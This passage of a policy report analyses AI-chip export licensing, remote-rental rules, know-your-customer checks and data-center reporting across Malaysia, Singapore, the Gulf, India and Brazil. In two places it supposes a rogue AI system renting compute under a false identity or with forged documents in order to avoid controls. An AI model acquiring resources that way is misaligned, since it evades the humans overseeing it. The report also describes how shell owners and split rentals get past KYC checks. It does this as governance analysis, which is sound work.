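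The two Johor buyers could be on the same street and order the same servers, but a US official examines the Malaysian firm before delivery, while the American hyperscaler's chips only appear in a report. This difference is reasonable if the main worry is that chips will go missing, because a large American company has a lot to lose if they do. It is less reassuring if the worry is who later rents the chips.

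If the Frankfurt company had a Chinese parent, it would need a license. A German company would need one to later reexport its chips to Johor, and the hyperscaler would need one to sell some of its servers to the Malaysian firm, because the rule also covers transfers within Malaysia. These later moves are harder to police than the original deliveries. The German firm would have to realize it needed a license and apply, or somebody would have to notice that it hadn't.

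The Frankfurt example applies to many other countries. Canada, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, the Netherlands, Norway, Japan, South Korea, India and Australia all have sizable data-center industries, and none of them is in the three country groups or on the list of five. Under the destination rules, a criminal group with no Chinese connection could set up a company in any of these countries and buy H100s without applying for a US license, although the seller's own checks might stop the sale.

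Export licenses also don't apply to deliveries within the United States, which has more than half of the world's AI computing capacity. To count the chips that a licensing official has examined, an assessor therefore has to start with the minority that are abroad, then subtract those in countries that need no license and those that went to exempt American buyers.

The last of these subtractions is often impossible with public data. For example, the owner of the chips at the 584,000 H100e campus in Johor is unknown. The next delivery there will need a license if the owner is Malaysian or Singaporean, but only a report if the owner is American.

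### Licenses from other governments

Malaysia is the clearest example of another government licensing AI chips itself. Since July 2025, anyone exporting high-performance US chips from Malaysia, or moving them through the country, has needed a permit and has had to give the authorities 30 days' notice. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that the government wanted to "close regulatory gaps" while it considered adding AI chips to the items its main export control law covers. In principle, the permit complements the US license, because it covers chips leaving Malaysia and the US license covers chips entering it.

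Malaysia has the legal power to stop a chip from leaving, but it often lacks the records to enforce the new rules. On December 1, 2026, it asked the United States for the names of the companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. The minister responsible, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the authorities were struggling because they had no proper records of chip customers in the country, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). Computing capacity in Malaysia can therefore remain uncovered by the controls even though two governments claim authority over it.

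Singapore's prosecutors used ordinary criminal law to charge three men with fraud over the final destination of AI servers shipped from Singapore to Malaysia. A fraud charge requires a false statement, so it would not apply to a buyer who was open about where the servers were going.

The British government has announced changes to its lists of military and dual-use goods, due to take effect on December 1, 2026 (notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions, *Notice to Exporters 2026/24*, 2026). An assessor would need to check the amended lists for AI accelerators before counting Britain as a second licensing authority, because a country can regularly update its export controls without requiring licenses for AI chips.

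### Choosing countries by diversion risk

The main argument for requiring licenses only for risky destinations is that it places less burden on other countries and on regulators. The AI Diffusion Rule would have imposed caps on more than 120 countries, most of which had never been accused of passing chips to China. A short list lets a small licensing agency focus on the places where chips have reportedly gone missing. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, allegedly channeled more than $7.5 billion in Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through its subsidiaries in the region. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The list includes Singapore; Malaysia, where the authorities are checking whether imported chips have since left the country; and Indonesia, where officials raided a Megaspeed subsidiary.

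Such a list comes after the trade it is meant to stop. Malaysia began requiring its own permits in July 2025 because of suspected smuggling, but the US did not require licenses for Malaysia until 16 months later. If the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, it grows almost fivefold in 16 months (3.3^(16/12) ≈ 4.9), so about 80% of the capacity that existed when the list took effect would have been sold during the delay. The figure for Malaysia alone may be quite different, but any delay of this length allows a large share of the chips to be sold before the requirement applies.

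Smugglers can also move to countries that are not on the list. A broker who can no longer get chips in Malaysia can register a company in the Philippines. The headquarters test would catch the new company if its Chinese parent were visible, but a professional smuggler would hide that connection.

Singapore objects more to being suspected than to the method. Its government called the country a trusted business hub with a strong rule of law and said it did not condone companies that use their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws. According to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026), Singapore's ministries are also exploring with US officials how to arrange "trusted access" for Singapore companies. Some Singaporean buyers might then be treated more like American ones, which would spare honest companies a license application. But somebody would have to decide which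 companies to trust, and that could be difficult, since Megaspeed was an Nvidia partner before the allegations became public.

The power to add countries and the threat of penalties are meant to make up for the delay. The threat gives governments a reason to act before they are listed, and those already on the list have at least responded. Thailand's vice minister for commerce said the country didn't want to become a transshipment hub and would examine data centers more closely. But Malaysia's missing records suggest that even a willing government may be unable to track the chips.

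To add a country quickly, US officials also need to spot chip diversion there early. The new monthly reports cover American buyers in the five countries already listed, so officials would learn little from them about a surge of orders elsewhere. For that, they would need regular figures on chip deliveries to countries where no license is required.

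## Checking who may rent chips remotely

A company that cannot get a license to buy advanced chips can often rent them instead. Until November 2026, US export rules generally allowed this, even for Chinese companies that could not legally receive an H100. Whether a renter needs permission now depends on where the chips are, where the renter is headquartered, how much it rents and what it does with them.

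### Why renting was not an export

In October 2008, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received a letter asking how the export regulations applied to cloud computing. BIS (2009) answered that providing computing capacity is a service outside the regulations, because the provider does not ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user. A provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality.

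The answer had exceptions. A provider that sent its customer controlled software or technical manuals would be exporting those. Americans also needed a license for any service, including computing, that they knew would directly help certain countries build missiles or help anyone build chemical or biological weapons. But this license rule depended on what the provider knew, and according to the letter to BIS, a provider cannot see which application a customer is running.

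BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software, concluding that a foreign customer who uses a program on a US server without downloading it has not received an export of that program. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) notes that BIS wrote these opinions about particular facts, not as a complete set of rules for the cloud. The opinions were still the government's position when it restricted AI chips in 2022, so a Chinese laboratory that could not import an A100 could log in to one abroad.

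*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) lists some of the known cases of Chinese companies using advanced chips remotely. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. These arrangements were all legal at the time.

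### Attempts to close the gap

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that could be useful for cyberattacks. A critic quoted in ITPro's *US proposes new ‘know-your-customer’ restrictions on cloud providers* predicted that Chinese users would get around the rule through umbrella companies in the United States, and that other customers would move to foreign clouds. The proposal does not seem to have taken effect. In May 2026, Tan still described the cloud as a largely unregulated channel.

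Congress tried to change the definition instead. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network if the Secretary of Commerce finds that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The House passed an early version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. A new version passed the House in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, and in March it was before the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins. It had not become law when Tan wrote in May. If it becomes law, BIS would still have to decide which items, renters and uses need a license.

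BIS also made customer checks a condition of licenses it already issues. Under the January 2026 policy on chips for China (Federal Register, 2026), the company receiving the chips must have "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using them remotely. The main concern is customers on US prohibited lists or with ties to foreign militaries, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). This condition applies only to chips that need such a license.

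The November 2026 rule goes much further. Its new § 744.24 requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips that will go into a data center providing a large amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or another D:5 country. Legally, it restricts moving the chip, and renting the chip out is still not an export in itself. That is probably why the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes the rule as narrowing the old position without entirely overturning it.

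### What § 744.24 requires

The license requirement applies if the party moving the chips has "knowledge" of how the data center will use them. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by not asking. A server maker supplying a data center built for ByteDance would have trouble claiming that it didn't know. If a customer has lied convincingly, though, the seller may have done nothing wrong. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects sellers and data centers to investigate direct and indirect ownership. The rule also covers indirect access, so the requirement still applies if the Chinese customer goes through a reseller.

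Renters face the same headquarters test that has applied to chip buyers since November 17, 2023 (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered*, 2026). A Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba is therefore treated the same as Alibaba.

The threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s, equals about 300 of the newer B200s (758 ÷ 2.53). These would fill a little over four of Nvidia's 72-chip racks and need roughly 0.6 megawatts. Tencent's contract works out to $80,000 per chip, so 300 chips would cost about $24 million on the same terms. The threshold is low compared with the clusters that train frontier models, but it still allows a substantial amount of computing.

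A provider cannot stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among connected buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold also applies across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. It is less clear whether a data center must add together the chips its Chinese customers rent. BIS writes of access for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster writes of access for "companies". Two unrelated Chinese customers renting 500 H100s each would be under the threshold if counted separately and over it if counted together. The firm suggests that companies address the threshold and the counting method in their public comments, so BIS may yet clarify this.

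The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. Suppose a data center in Johor bought 2,000 H100s in 2024 for European customers and in 2027 offers them to a Chinese company. The chips stay in their racks, but the export regulations treat a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer. The data center's owner or operator therefore needs a license, even if it had no part in the original purchase. Putting the chips in a foreign-made server doesn't remove this requirement, because the usual exemption for foreign goods with a small share of US content does not apply here.

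Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for a social media feed, are exempt. BIS says they do not pose the same threat. The exemption is hard to police because the same chips can run recommendations one week and train a language model the next. ByteDance, for example, does both. A provider would need to know what ByteDance was running to tell whether its use of the chips was exempt. According to Tan, cloud companies generally say they do not monitor their customers' workloads, although they have the technical means to do so.

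Data centers that were already serving large Chinese customers have 90 days from November 19, 2026, or until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Many contracts in Southeast Asia run five to seven years, so the deadline will fall partway through them. A provider that carries on without a license would "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for a company that plans to buy the next generation of chips, but weaker for one that already has all the chips it wants. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies contestable.

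BIS will review license applications case by case and may approve them, but in the rule's first weeks it had not yet built up a record of decisions. An assessor should therefore count a covered rental as one that the US government can stop, and wait for evidence before judging whether it does.

### Six rentals under the rule

These examples use the two deals that Tan describes and four invented ones. The real deals were signed before the rule, so the 90-day deadline applies to them if they are still running.

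| Renter | Chips and location | Total TPP | License? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech (Shanghai) | 2,300 Blackwell chips, Indonesia | About 92 million | Yes |
| Tencent | 15,000 B200s, Japanese provider | About 600 million | Yes |
| Chinese company | 700 H100s at each of three unconnected providers abroad | 11.1 million each | No |
| Chinese social media company | 5,000 H100s in Johor, for recommendations only | 79 million | No |
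| Chinese company | 5,000 H100s in Virginia | 79 million | No |
| European company run by a criminal group | 5,000 H100s in Frankfurt | 79 million | No |

The rental rule covers Tencent's deal even though Japan is not on the list of countries to which chip exports require a license. In this respect, it is broader than the destination rules.

The company with three providers has 2,100 H100s without a license. To collect 20,000 the same way, it would need 27 providers, each renting out at most 757. The company would have many contracts to manage, and training one model across so many sites would be slow. If it connected the sites into a single system, they might also become linked data centers, but each provider might not know about the other 26. Splitting a rental is more practical for work that divides easily, such as running many copies of a finished model.

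As with purchases, the headquarters test does not stop the criminal group from renting chips, however many it wants. A rogue AI system renting under a false identity could choose an identity from a country the rule does not cover.

### Chips inside the United States

Export licenses do not apply to imports or to deliveries within the United States, and BIS describes the rule's target as "overseas" data centers. However, BIS also uses the words "wherever located", and *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the license requirement as covering data centers anywhere.

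A Chinese company can therefore rent chips in Virginia without a license under § 744.24. Tan had already pointed out that BIS has few ways to control rentals inside the United States, because even a sale to a foreign company's American subsidiary is not an export if the chips stay in the country. The Remote Access Security Act would cover these rentals, since it applies to foreigners' access to items in the United States as well as abroad.

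The omission is large because more than half of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States. Tan thinks Chinese companies have probably rented there already, but little public information exists about how much. They seem to prefer other countries because the US government can more easily collect intelligence on what they do in American data centers. Six months before the rule, Tan warned that restricting only foreign rentals would push Chinese companies toward American ones.

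The United States may get some benefit from Chinese companies renting chips from American cloud providers. US surveillance law allows the government to collect information from these providers about foreigners abroad, so it could learn something about Chinese AI development. It also keeps some leverage, because it could restrict access later. But intelligence agencies can watch only the customers they know about, and a Chinese company that rents through an American shell company will not look foreign.

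### What a provider can verify

A KYC check normally starts with the customer's name, registration documents, address and bank details. The provider compares these with public company registers, asks who owns the company, traces ownership up to the ultimate parent and checks all the names against sanctions and export-control lists. After opening the account, it can keep checking payments and where users log in from.

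Suppose a Chinese company wants to rent 1,000 H100s in Frankfurt, or 15.8 million TPP. It pays a resident of Lisbon to set up a Portuguese company and hold the shares. The provider finds the company in the register and confirms that the shareholder's passport is genuine, no name is on a restricted-party list and the money comes from a European bank. These checks are done correctly, but the provider can't see the private agreement under which the shareholder takes orders from the Chinese company. The rental still needs a license if the Chinese company is really the parent, but nobody applies for one because the only people who know about the arrangement are hiding it.

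Some signs could reveal the arrangement. At Tencent's price, computing power equal to 1,000 H100s would cost about $32 million, an unusual purchase for a new company without staff or revenue. The provider could ask where the money came from, demand financial accounts or visit the office. Latham & Watkins recommends checking customers' locations and internet addresses and logging who uses the system. However, a customer can disguise its location with a virtual private network, and a patient buyer could use an older company with a plausible business.

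Resellers make the problem harder. If a data center rents 5,000 chips to a local cloud company, which then rents them to fifty customers, the data center may only have documents on the cloud company. The cloud company would have to pass on its customers' details, and it has little reason to do so if it profits from a hidden customer. Tan adds that BIS already struggles to enforce the rules on physical chips with its current staff, so most of the checking would fall to the providers.

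Better ownership checks would help mainly against the Chinese company. Providers would also inconvenience the criminal group if they asked every large customer to prove what its business is and where its money comes from. An AI system with forged documents might fail if the provider required a meeting in person.

### Identity checks in other countries

There is little public evidence of comparable duties for AI chips outside the United States. Sanctions in the European Union and the United Kingdom prohibit business with listed people and companies, so providers there have reason to check customers' names against the sanctions lists. But these checks find only listed customers, and sanctions don't require providers to identify the real owner of every large customer.

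China requires real-name registration for many online services, which helps the Chinese authorities find out who is renting computing power inside the country. They would have no reason to stop a company they support, but the requirement could be a real obstacle for a private criminal group.

Singapore's fraud charges concerned shipments of servers, not the identity of people renting them. In the Gulf, most chips for data centers need a US license, so BIS can require identity checks on renters as a condition of delivery. The checks may vary from one license to another.

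Malaysia has advised its data centers not to host, lease space to or provide services to seven companies on a US blacklist, including Megaspeed, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). The advice could cut off those seven, but a new company with the same people behind it would not be on the list. Malaysia has a list check, and the European Union and United Kingdom have sanctions screening, but neither should count as a full know-your-customer (KYC) duty for AI chips without further evidence.

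### How much computing power China rents

No public record shows how many chips Chinese companies rent. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated that they rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents.

The two ends of the range differ so much because they measure different things. To estimate the upper end, King started with the roughly 20 million H100e sold from 2022 through 2025 and removed sales to China and to companies that do not provide cloud services, which left about 16 million. Subtracting the chips used by American frontier laboratories left about 11 million. After reviewing the smaller buyers, King estimated that about 9 million H100e could be available to rent. Chinese companies would reach this figure only if no other customer in the world rented any of these chips.

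The lower figure comes from press reports and company statements about actual rentals, so it leaves out any that journalists haven't found. A single site can also change it substantially. The 584,000 H100e campus in Johor is almost as large as the entire lower figure.

King thinks the true amount is probably near 670,000, if the reports are accurate. Analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk used a simulation and estimated about 1 million. Chinese companies owned 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, so these amounts would add 58% and 86%, respectively, to their computing power. The upper bound would multiply it almost ninefold, which would be hard to reconcile with everything else known about Chinese AI companies.

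Another approach is to estimate how much computing power China's AI industry needs and subtract what it owns. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts demand at about 2.8 million H100e, but acknowledges that the method involves a lot of guesswork. Subtracting the 1.16 million counted as owned leaves about 1.6 million. Rentals cannot explain all of that, because the remainder also includes smuggled chips, chips bought after 2025, and any error in the demand estimate.

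For the denial test's state-backed company, a reasonable starting range for all Chinese companies' rentals before the November rule is 0.7 to 1 million H100e. Most of the rentals reporters have found are abroad and far above 12 million TPP, so they now need a license unless they qualify for the recommender exemption. Providers that apply by February 2027 will have to tell BIS about these customers, which may give the government its first proper count of large Chinese rentals abroad, though it still won't have one for the chips in Virginia.

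## Finding large data centers with few duties to report

When a cloud provider checks a customer's identity, it keeps the results. A government sees them only if it asks or if a law requires the provider to report them. Most reporting laws in this area cover AI models or electricity.

### What a government can know

An assessor wants to know whether a data center exists, how much power it draws, which chips it holds, who its customers are, and whether anyone is using it for a large training run. Different people have this information. A large site needs planning permission and a grid connection, so local officials usually know that it exists and the power company knows how much power it draws. The owner of the chips knows how many there are, although a customs form may describe them only as servers. The provider knows its direct customers, and sometimes only the customer knows that it is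 training a model.

The United States briefly had the broadest reporting duty. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including who held its weights and how it performed in safety tests. Companies also had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster they acquired or possessed that met a threshold of 10^20 operations per second in a single data center. The order did not specify a bit length for these operations. An H100 can perform 9.895 × 10^14 dense 16-bit operations per second, so the threshold was about 101,000 H100s, or half as many if 8-bit operations count. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before a final rule appeared.

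The state laws passed since then do not require companies to report their clusters. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, places similar duties on large developers, who must report incidents within 72 hours. A company that only rents out its chips has no duties under either law.

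The EU AI Act has a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its general-purpose model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, so the notice can arrive before training ends. The developer must also record the computing power used for training and give the Commission those records on demand. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting their sale and fining developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the duties apply only to companies that put a model on the EU market, so a company that trains a model in Johor and sells it only in Asia has nothing to report to the Commission.

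Under the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, a data center with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report its location, owner, operator and energy use every year. At 2.09 kilowatts per B200, 500 kilowatts can power 239 chips, or about 605 H100e. The US rental rule starts at 758 H100e, so a European site with enough B200s to come under that rule must also file an energy report. But the report doesn't have to include the number of AI chips or the names of customers, and the Commission publishes only totals.

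| Law | Existence of the site | Power | Chips | Customers | Large training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | Yes, for very large clusters | No | Total computing power | No | Yes, above 10^26 operations |
| California and New York | No | No | No | No | Only through reports on models and incidents |
| EU AI Act | No | No | No | No | Yes, above 10^25, for models on the EU market |
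| EU energy reporting | Yes, from 500 kW | Yes | No | No | No |

Suppose a company rents 20,000 H100s in Johor to train a model. If the chips run at 40% of their theoretical 16-bit speed, a plausible rate for training, they perform about 6.8 × 10^23 operations a day. The model passes the EU threshold after 15 days and California's after 146. If the company stops after 60 days and keeps the model out of Europe, it doesn't have to report anything under any of these laws. The cluster would also have been too small to trigger the revoked American reporting duty.

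### Malaysia

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. That leaves 18% for all other countries, or 6.5 to 8 million H100e of the current stock. Some of it is in Europe, where at least the energy rules apply. Malaysia probably has the largest concentration in Southeast Asia.

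In November 2026, 55 of Malaysia's 117 approved data center projects were operating, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). The trade minister told reporters that the 117 projects have a combined maximum power demand of about 23,500 megawatts, a figure repeated in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). If computing equipment used 18,000 of those megawatts and all of it were B200 servers, Malaysia would have about 22 million H100e, roughly half of the world's current total.

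That will not happen soon, if at all. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators sign up for far more electricity than they need in order to lock in the price, and that the profit can outweigh the penalty for not using it. The manager also thought that up to half of the capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia might never be built because of the new US rules. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded when the AI Diffusion Rule came out in January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel estimated that Malaysia had been adding around 3 gigawatts of capacity over the previous few years. An assessor counting chips should start from roughly that figure and leave out the 23.5 gigawatts.

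Malaysia's data center pipeline has a mix of owners. Kenanga Research, a Malaysian firm, estimated that American hyperscalers could move about 36% of their overseas capacity back to the United States, affecting about 10% of Malaysia's pipeline, as reported in Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026). That would put the hyperscalers' share of the capacity Kenanga counted at about 28% (10 ÷ 36). Local companies such as YTL, regional developers such as DayOne and Chinese-linked firms account for much of the rest.

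Malaysian law controls AI chips mainly when they leave the country. The permit rule of July 2025 uses a section of the Strategic Trade Act that covers goods not on the official control list. Customs officers have used the rule. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that they seized 72 servers that were declared as "computer components" and would have needed a permit to leave. A company that imports chips honestly and keeps them in Johor does not need the permit, no matter who rents them.

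This is why Malaysia still had to ask the US who imports the chips, despite having a permit rule. With a list of buyers, the authorities could track shipments in a public registry, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

A few weeks earlier, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, had faced a different legal limit over Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, which reportedly ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data center in Johor. Johari said he could not see what law would apply if the company had bought the chips for its own use in data centers, Reuters (2026) reported in *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*. Twelve days later, Malaysia advised data centers to stop serving Speedmatrix because the United States had blacklisted it, a power Malaysia had no equivalent of.

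The law Malaysia is considering would require companies that want to build a data center to disclose its operator, its location and the number of GPUs they bring in. This would provide more information about a site's existence and its chips than any law in the table above. As the minister has described it, though, the law would not cover customers, and it is unclear whether it would apply to the 55 sites already running. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has also said that Malaysia will enforce export laws but will not accept conditions that keep Chinese companies from investing there.

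### Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand

Singapore had about 1.4 gigawatts of data centers of all kinds in 2024, when its government said it would make room for at least 300 megawatts more. Land and electricity are scarce, so new operators must compete for government approval. The authorities therefore know who runs the large sites and roughly how much power they use. The main owners include American companies such as Equinix and Digital Realty, local ones such as Keppel, and the largest cloud companies.

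Approval to build a data center is separate from control over its chips. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) quotes Singapore as saying that it does not enforce "unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", but acts firmly against companies that break its own laws or engage in fraud. Breaking a US license rule is therefore not necessarily an offense in Singapore. But if a company lies to a supplier about where servers are going, prosecutors can charge it with fraud, as they have done in one case.

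Singapore's police are investigating Megaspeed on this basis, for suspected breaches of domestic law. The company's public filings, described by AsiaOne, show that its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue from zero to $294 million. They also name its parent company, Swiftdata, and two officers who serve both firms. An official checking an ordinary company register for unusual chip buyers could have noticed the ninety-fold rise in assets, but the filings would not have shown who was using the computers.

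No reliable total exists for AI capacity in Indonesia. One known cluster is the 2,300 Blackwell chips used by INF Tech of Shanghai, equal to about 5,800 H100e. The larger data-center companies include the state-controlled Telkom, the private firm DCI Indonesia, and American cloud companies. Indonesia requires private operators of electronic systems, including foreign ones, to register and to give the authorities access when an investigation requires it. Registration shows who runs a service but little about the hardware. Officials can also inspect sites. Ang reported that when they inspected Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary, they found unused server racks without GPUs.

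Thailand also lacks a reliable total. Amazon has announced $5 billion of investment in the country and Google $1 billion, and in January 2025 the Thai authorities approved a TikTok data-hosting project worth about $3.8 billion. Companies that apply for tax breaks have to describe their projects to the Board of Investment. Thailand's Computer Crime Act makes service providers keep traffic logs, and enough information to identify their users, for at least 90 days. The act is meant for tracing online offenses and does not require a provider to find out who ultimately owns a customer, even one that rents 5,000 chips.

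### The Gulf

Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi is the first part of the planned 5-gigawatt campus in the United Arab Emirates. The Emirati AI company G42 is building it for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, and the partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. Humain, the main company in Saudi Arabia, belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund and announced a target of 1.9 gigawatts by 2030. Neither country publishes a total for its operating AI chips.

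Local law matters less in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia because exports of advanced chips to both countries have needed US licenses since 2023. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or about 88,000 H100e per company if counted at the B200's rate. The department required both companies to meet security and reporting conditions. Microsoft had separately received licenses to send the Emirates chips equal to 60,400 A100s, or about 19,000 H100e (60,400 × 4,992 ÷ 15,832).

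These licenses can give the US government information that local law does not. A license can limit who may use the chips, require guards and access logs, and make the buyer report where the chips are. The Commerce Department did not publish the detailed conditions for G42 and Humain, so outsiders can count their chips as licensed but cannot check how much the two companies must reveal about their customers. Private deals can also set conditions. Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in 2024 came with security commitments backed by the US and UAE governments, and G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems.

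Both Gulf governments also have close ties to the companies that own the data centers, so they can learn about the chips without a reporting law. This helps an assessor only if those governments want to stop the actor in question.

### India and Brazil

The number of data centers in Brazil or India is a poor measure of AI computing there. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) lists 197 in Brazil and 153 in India as of August 2025, but these include sites that store bank records or serve web pages. Both countries' announced projects are much larger than such sites need to be. India's announced 5 gigawatts include a gigawatt-scale Google campus in Visakhapatnam and a project by the conglomerate Reliance in Jamnagar. In Brazil, the developer Scala has proposed a campus that could reach 4.75 gigawatts, and TikTok has announced a large data center in the state of Ceará.

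India has an unusually broad rule on customer records. In April 2022 its national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, ordered data centers and cloud providers to record each customer's validated name, address and contact details, the internet addresses assigned to it, the dates and purpose of the rental, and the customer's ownership pattern. Providers have to keep the records for at least five years after the customer leaves. The rule was meant for investigating cyberattacks and doesn't mention AI chips, but it applies to rentals of any size, including one of 5,000 H100s.

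The provider hands over the records only when the agency asks for them, and a shell company could still name a false owner in them. Even so, an Indian investigator who became suspicious would have a legal right to see the records, while providers in Malaysia may not keep such records at all.

Brazil's internet law requires many online services to keep access logs for six months, and its data protection law covers personal information. Neither law requires companies to report what chips they have or who owns their business customers. But several of Brazil's largest data-center companies have American owners. Ascenty, for example, is a joint venture between the American company Digital Realty and the Canadian investor Brookfield. Digital Realty has to obey US law, but it may own only the building, and someone else may own the servers inside.

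### Few of these sites are unregulated

No local law makes the operators of data centers like those in Johor report their chips or customers. People sometimes call these sites "unregulated", which is accurate in that sense but misleading if it suggests that nobody has any power over them.

A site may have a US owner, who must follow US law abroad. Its chips may have arrived under a US license with conditions, and its operator may have contracts with a landlord, chip supplier or bank that restrict what it does. If the chips are advanced US ones, the rental rule applies wherever they are. That rule produces information only when someone applies for a license or gets caught breaking it, so it is more a legal power than a way to find out what is in the building.

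Like Richardson and colleagues, Liu and Turobov (2026) distinguish a tie from control in *AI supply chain country report*. Their examples show how much ownership and territory can differ. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one is hosted in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam hosts four.

American ownership is the strongest of the ties because the United States can order a company to hand over records or close an account. But since the 2023 order was revoked, no general federal rule has required Amazon or Oracle to report its clusters, whether at home or in Johor. When exporters ship chips to exempt American buyers in Malaysia or the other four listed countries, they now report the shipments. The US government therefore has extensive power over these sites but only partial knowledge of what they contain. ChinaTalk argues that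 without some form of customer checks, the government cannot know how China uses rented computing power.

Contracts are weaker, and Megaspeed's partnership with Nvidia did not prevent the allegations against it. Lenders may be more effective, at least before construction. A property consultant told Mustaffa that projects in Johor with many Chinese customers, or with no clear way to comply with US rules, could struggle to get funding. But a bank has little influence over a data center once the owner has repaid its loans.

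Two American policies could also have opposite effects on US ownership of chips abroad. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* predicted that the January 2025 rule might shift ownership of chips in places like Johor to American hyperscalers. The exemption for US buyers in the November 2026 rule creates a similar incentive, which would increase the share of chips with a US owner. But President Trump announced in the same month that he wanted to restrict American companies from building data centers abroad, though the details are not settled. If the hyperscalers left and local companies took over their sites, Malaysia would have more capacity without a US owner, although those companies would need a license for any new chips.

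### Ranking the hosts

For a rough ranking, an assessor can count capacity as untied if it has no US owner, its chips were imported without a US license, no known contract limits its users, and the host country doesn't require records of the chips or of who owns the customers. Malaysia is the only host with a usable figure. American hyperscalers own about 28% of its identified capacity, so at most 72% is untied. That maximum assumes that no private contracts limit users, and it includes planned sites as well as operating ones. Planned sites whose chips haven't been bought yet will need licenses, unless the buyer is American.

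The other positions are judgments based on who owns the sites and when US licensing began. The order reflects the likely amount of untied capacity at sites already operating, so a small host country can rank below Malaysia even if a large share of its capacity is untied.

| Rank | Host | Share probably untied | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Malaysia | Up to 72% | Many non-US owners; no US license needed before November 2026 |
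| 2 | Indonesia | More than half | Local owners; registration says little about chips |
| 3 | Thailand | Around half | Mix of US, Chinese and local companies |
| 4 | Brazil | Around half | US owners of many buildings, but not necessarily of the chips |
| 5 | Singapore | Less than half | Many US owners; government approves new capacity |
| 6 | India | Little, if providers follow the records rule | Customer records for at least five years |
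| 7 | Saudi Arabia | Little | US licenses since 2023 |
| 8 | United Arab Emirates | Very little | US licenses since 2023, plus US operators |

Malaysia's position at the top is fairly secure, but its total depends heavily on who owns the chips at the DayOne campus in Johor. If Oracle owns them, they have an American owner and don't count. If a Malaysian or Singaporean company does, they are probably untied, and that campus alone would have half as much AI compute as all Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

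India has the least certain rank. It is the only one of the eight where a local company can still import H100s without a US license, so its rank depends entirely on whether providers keep the records and whether anyone asks for them. If providers ignore the rule, India could move close to the top as its planned campuses open. Coverage in Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil and Singapore should improve over time because non-American buyers there now need a license for each new shipment, but chips delivered earlier will remain in use for years.

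## Measuring what control over chip manufacture adds

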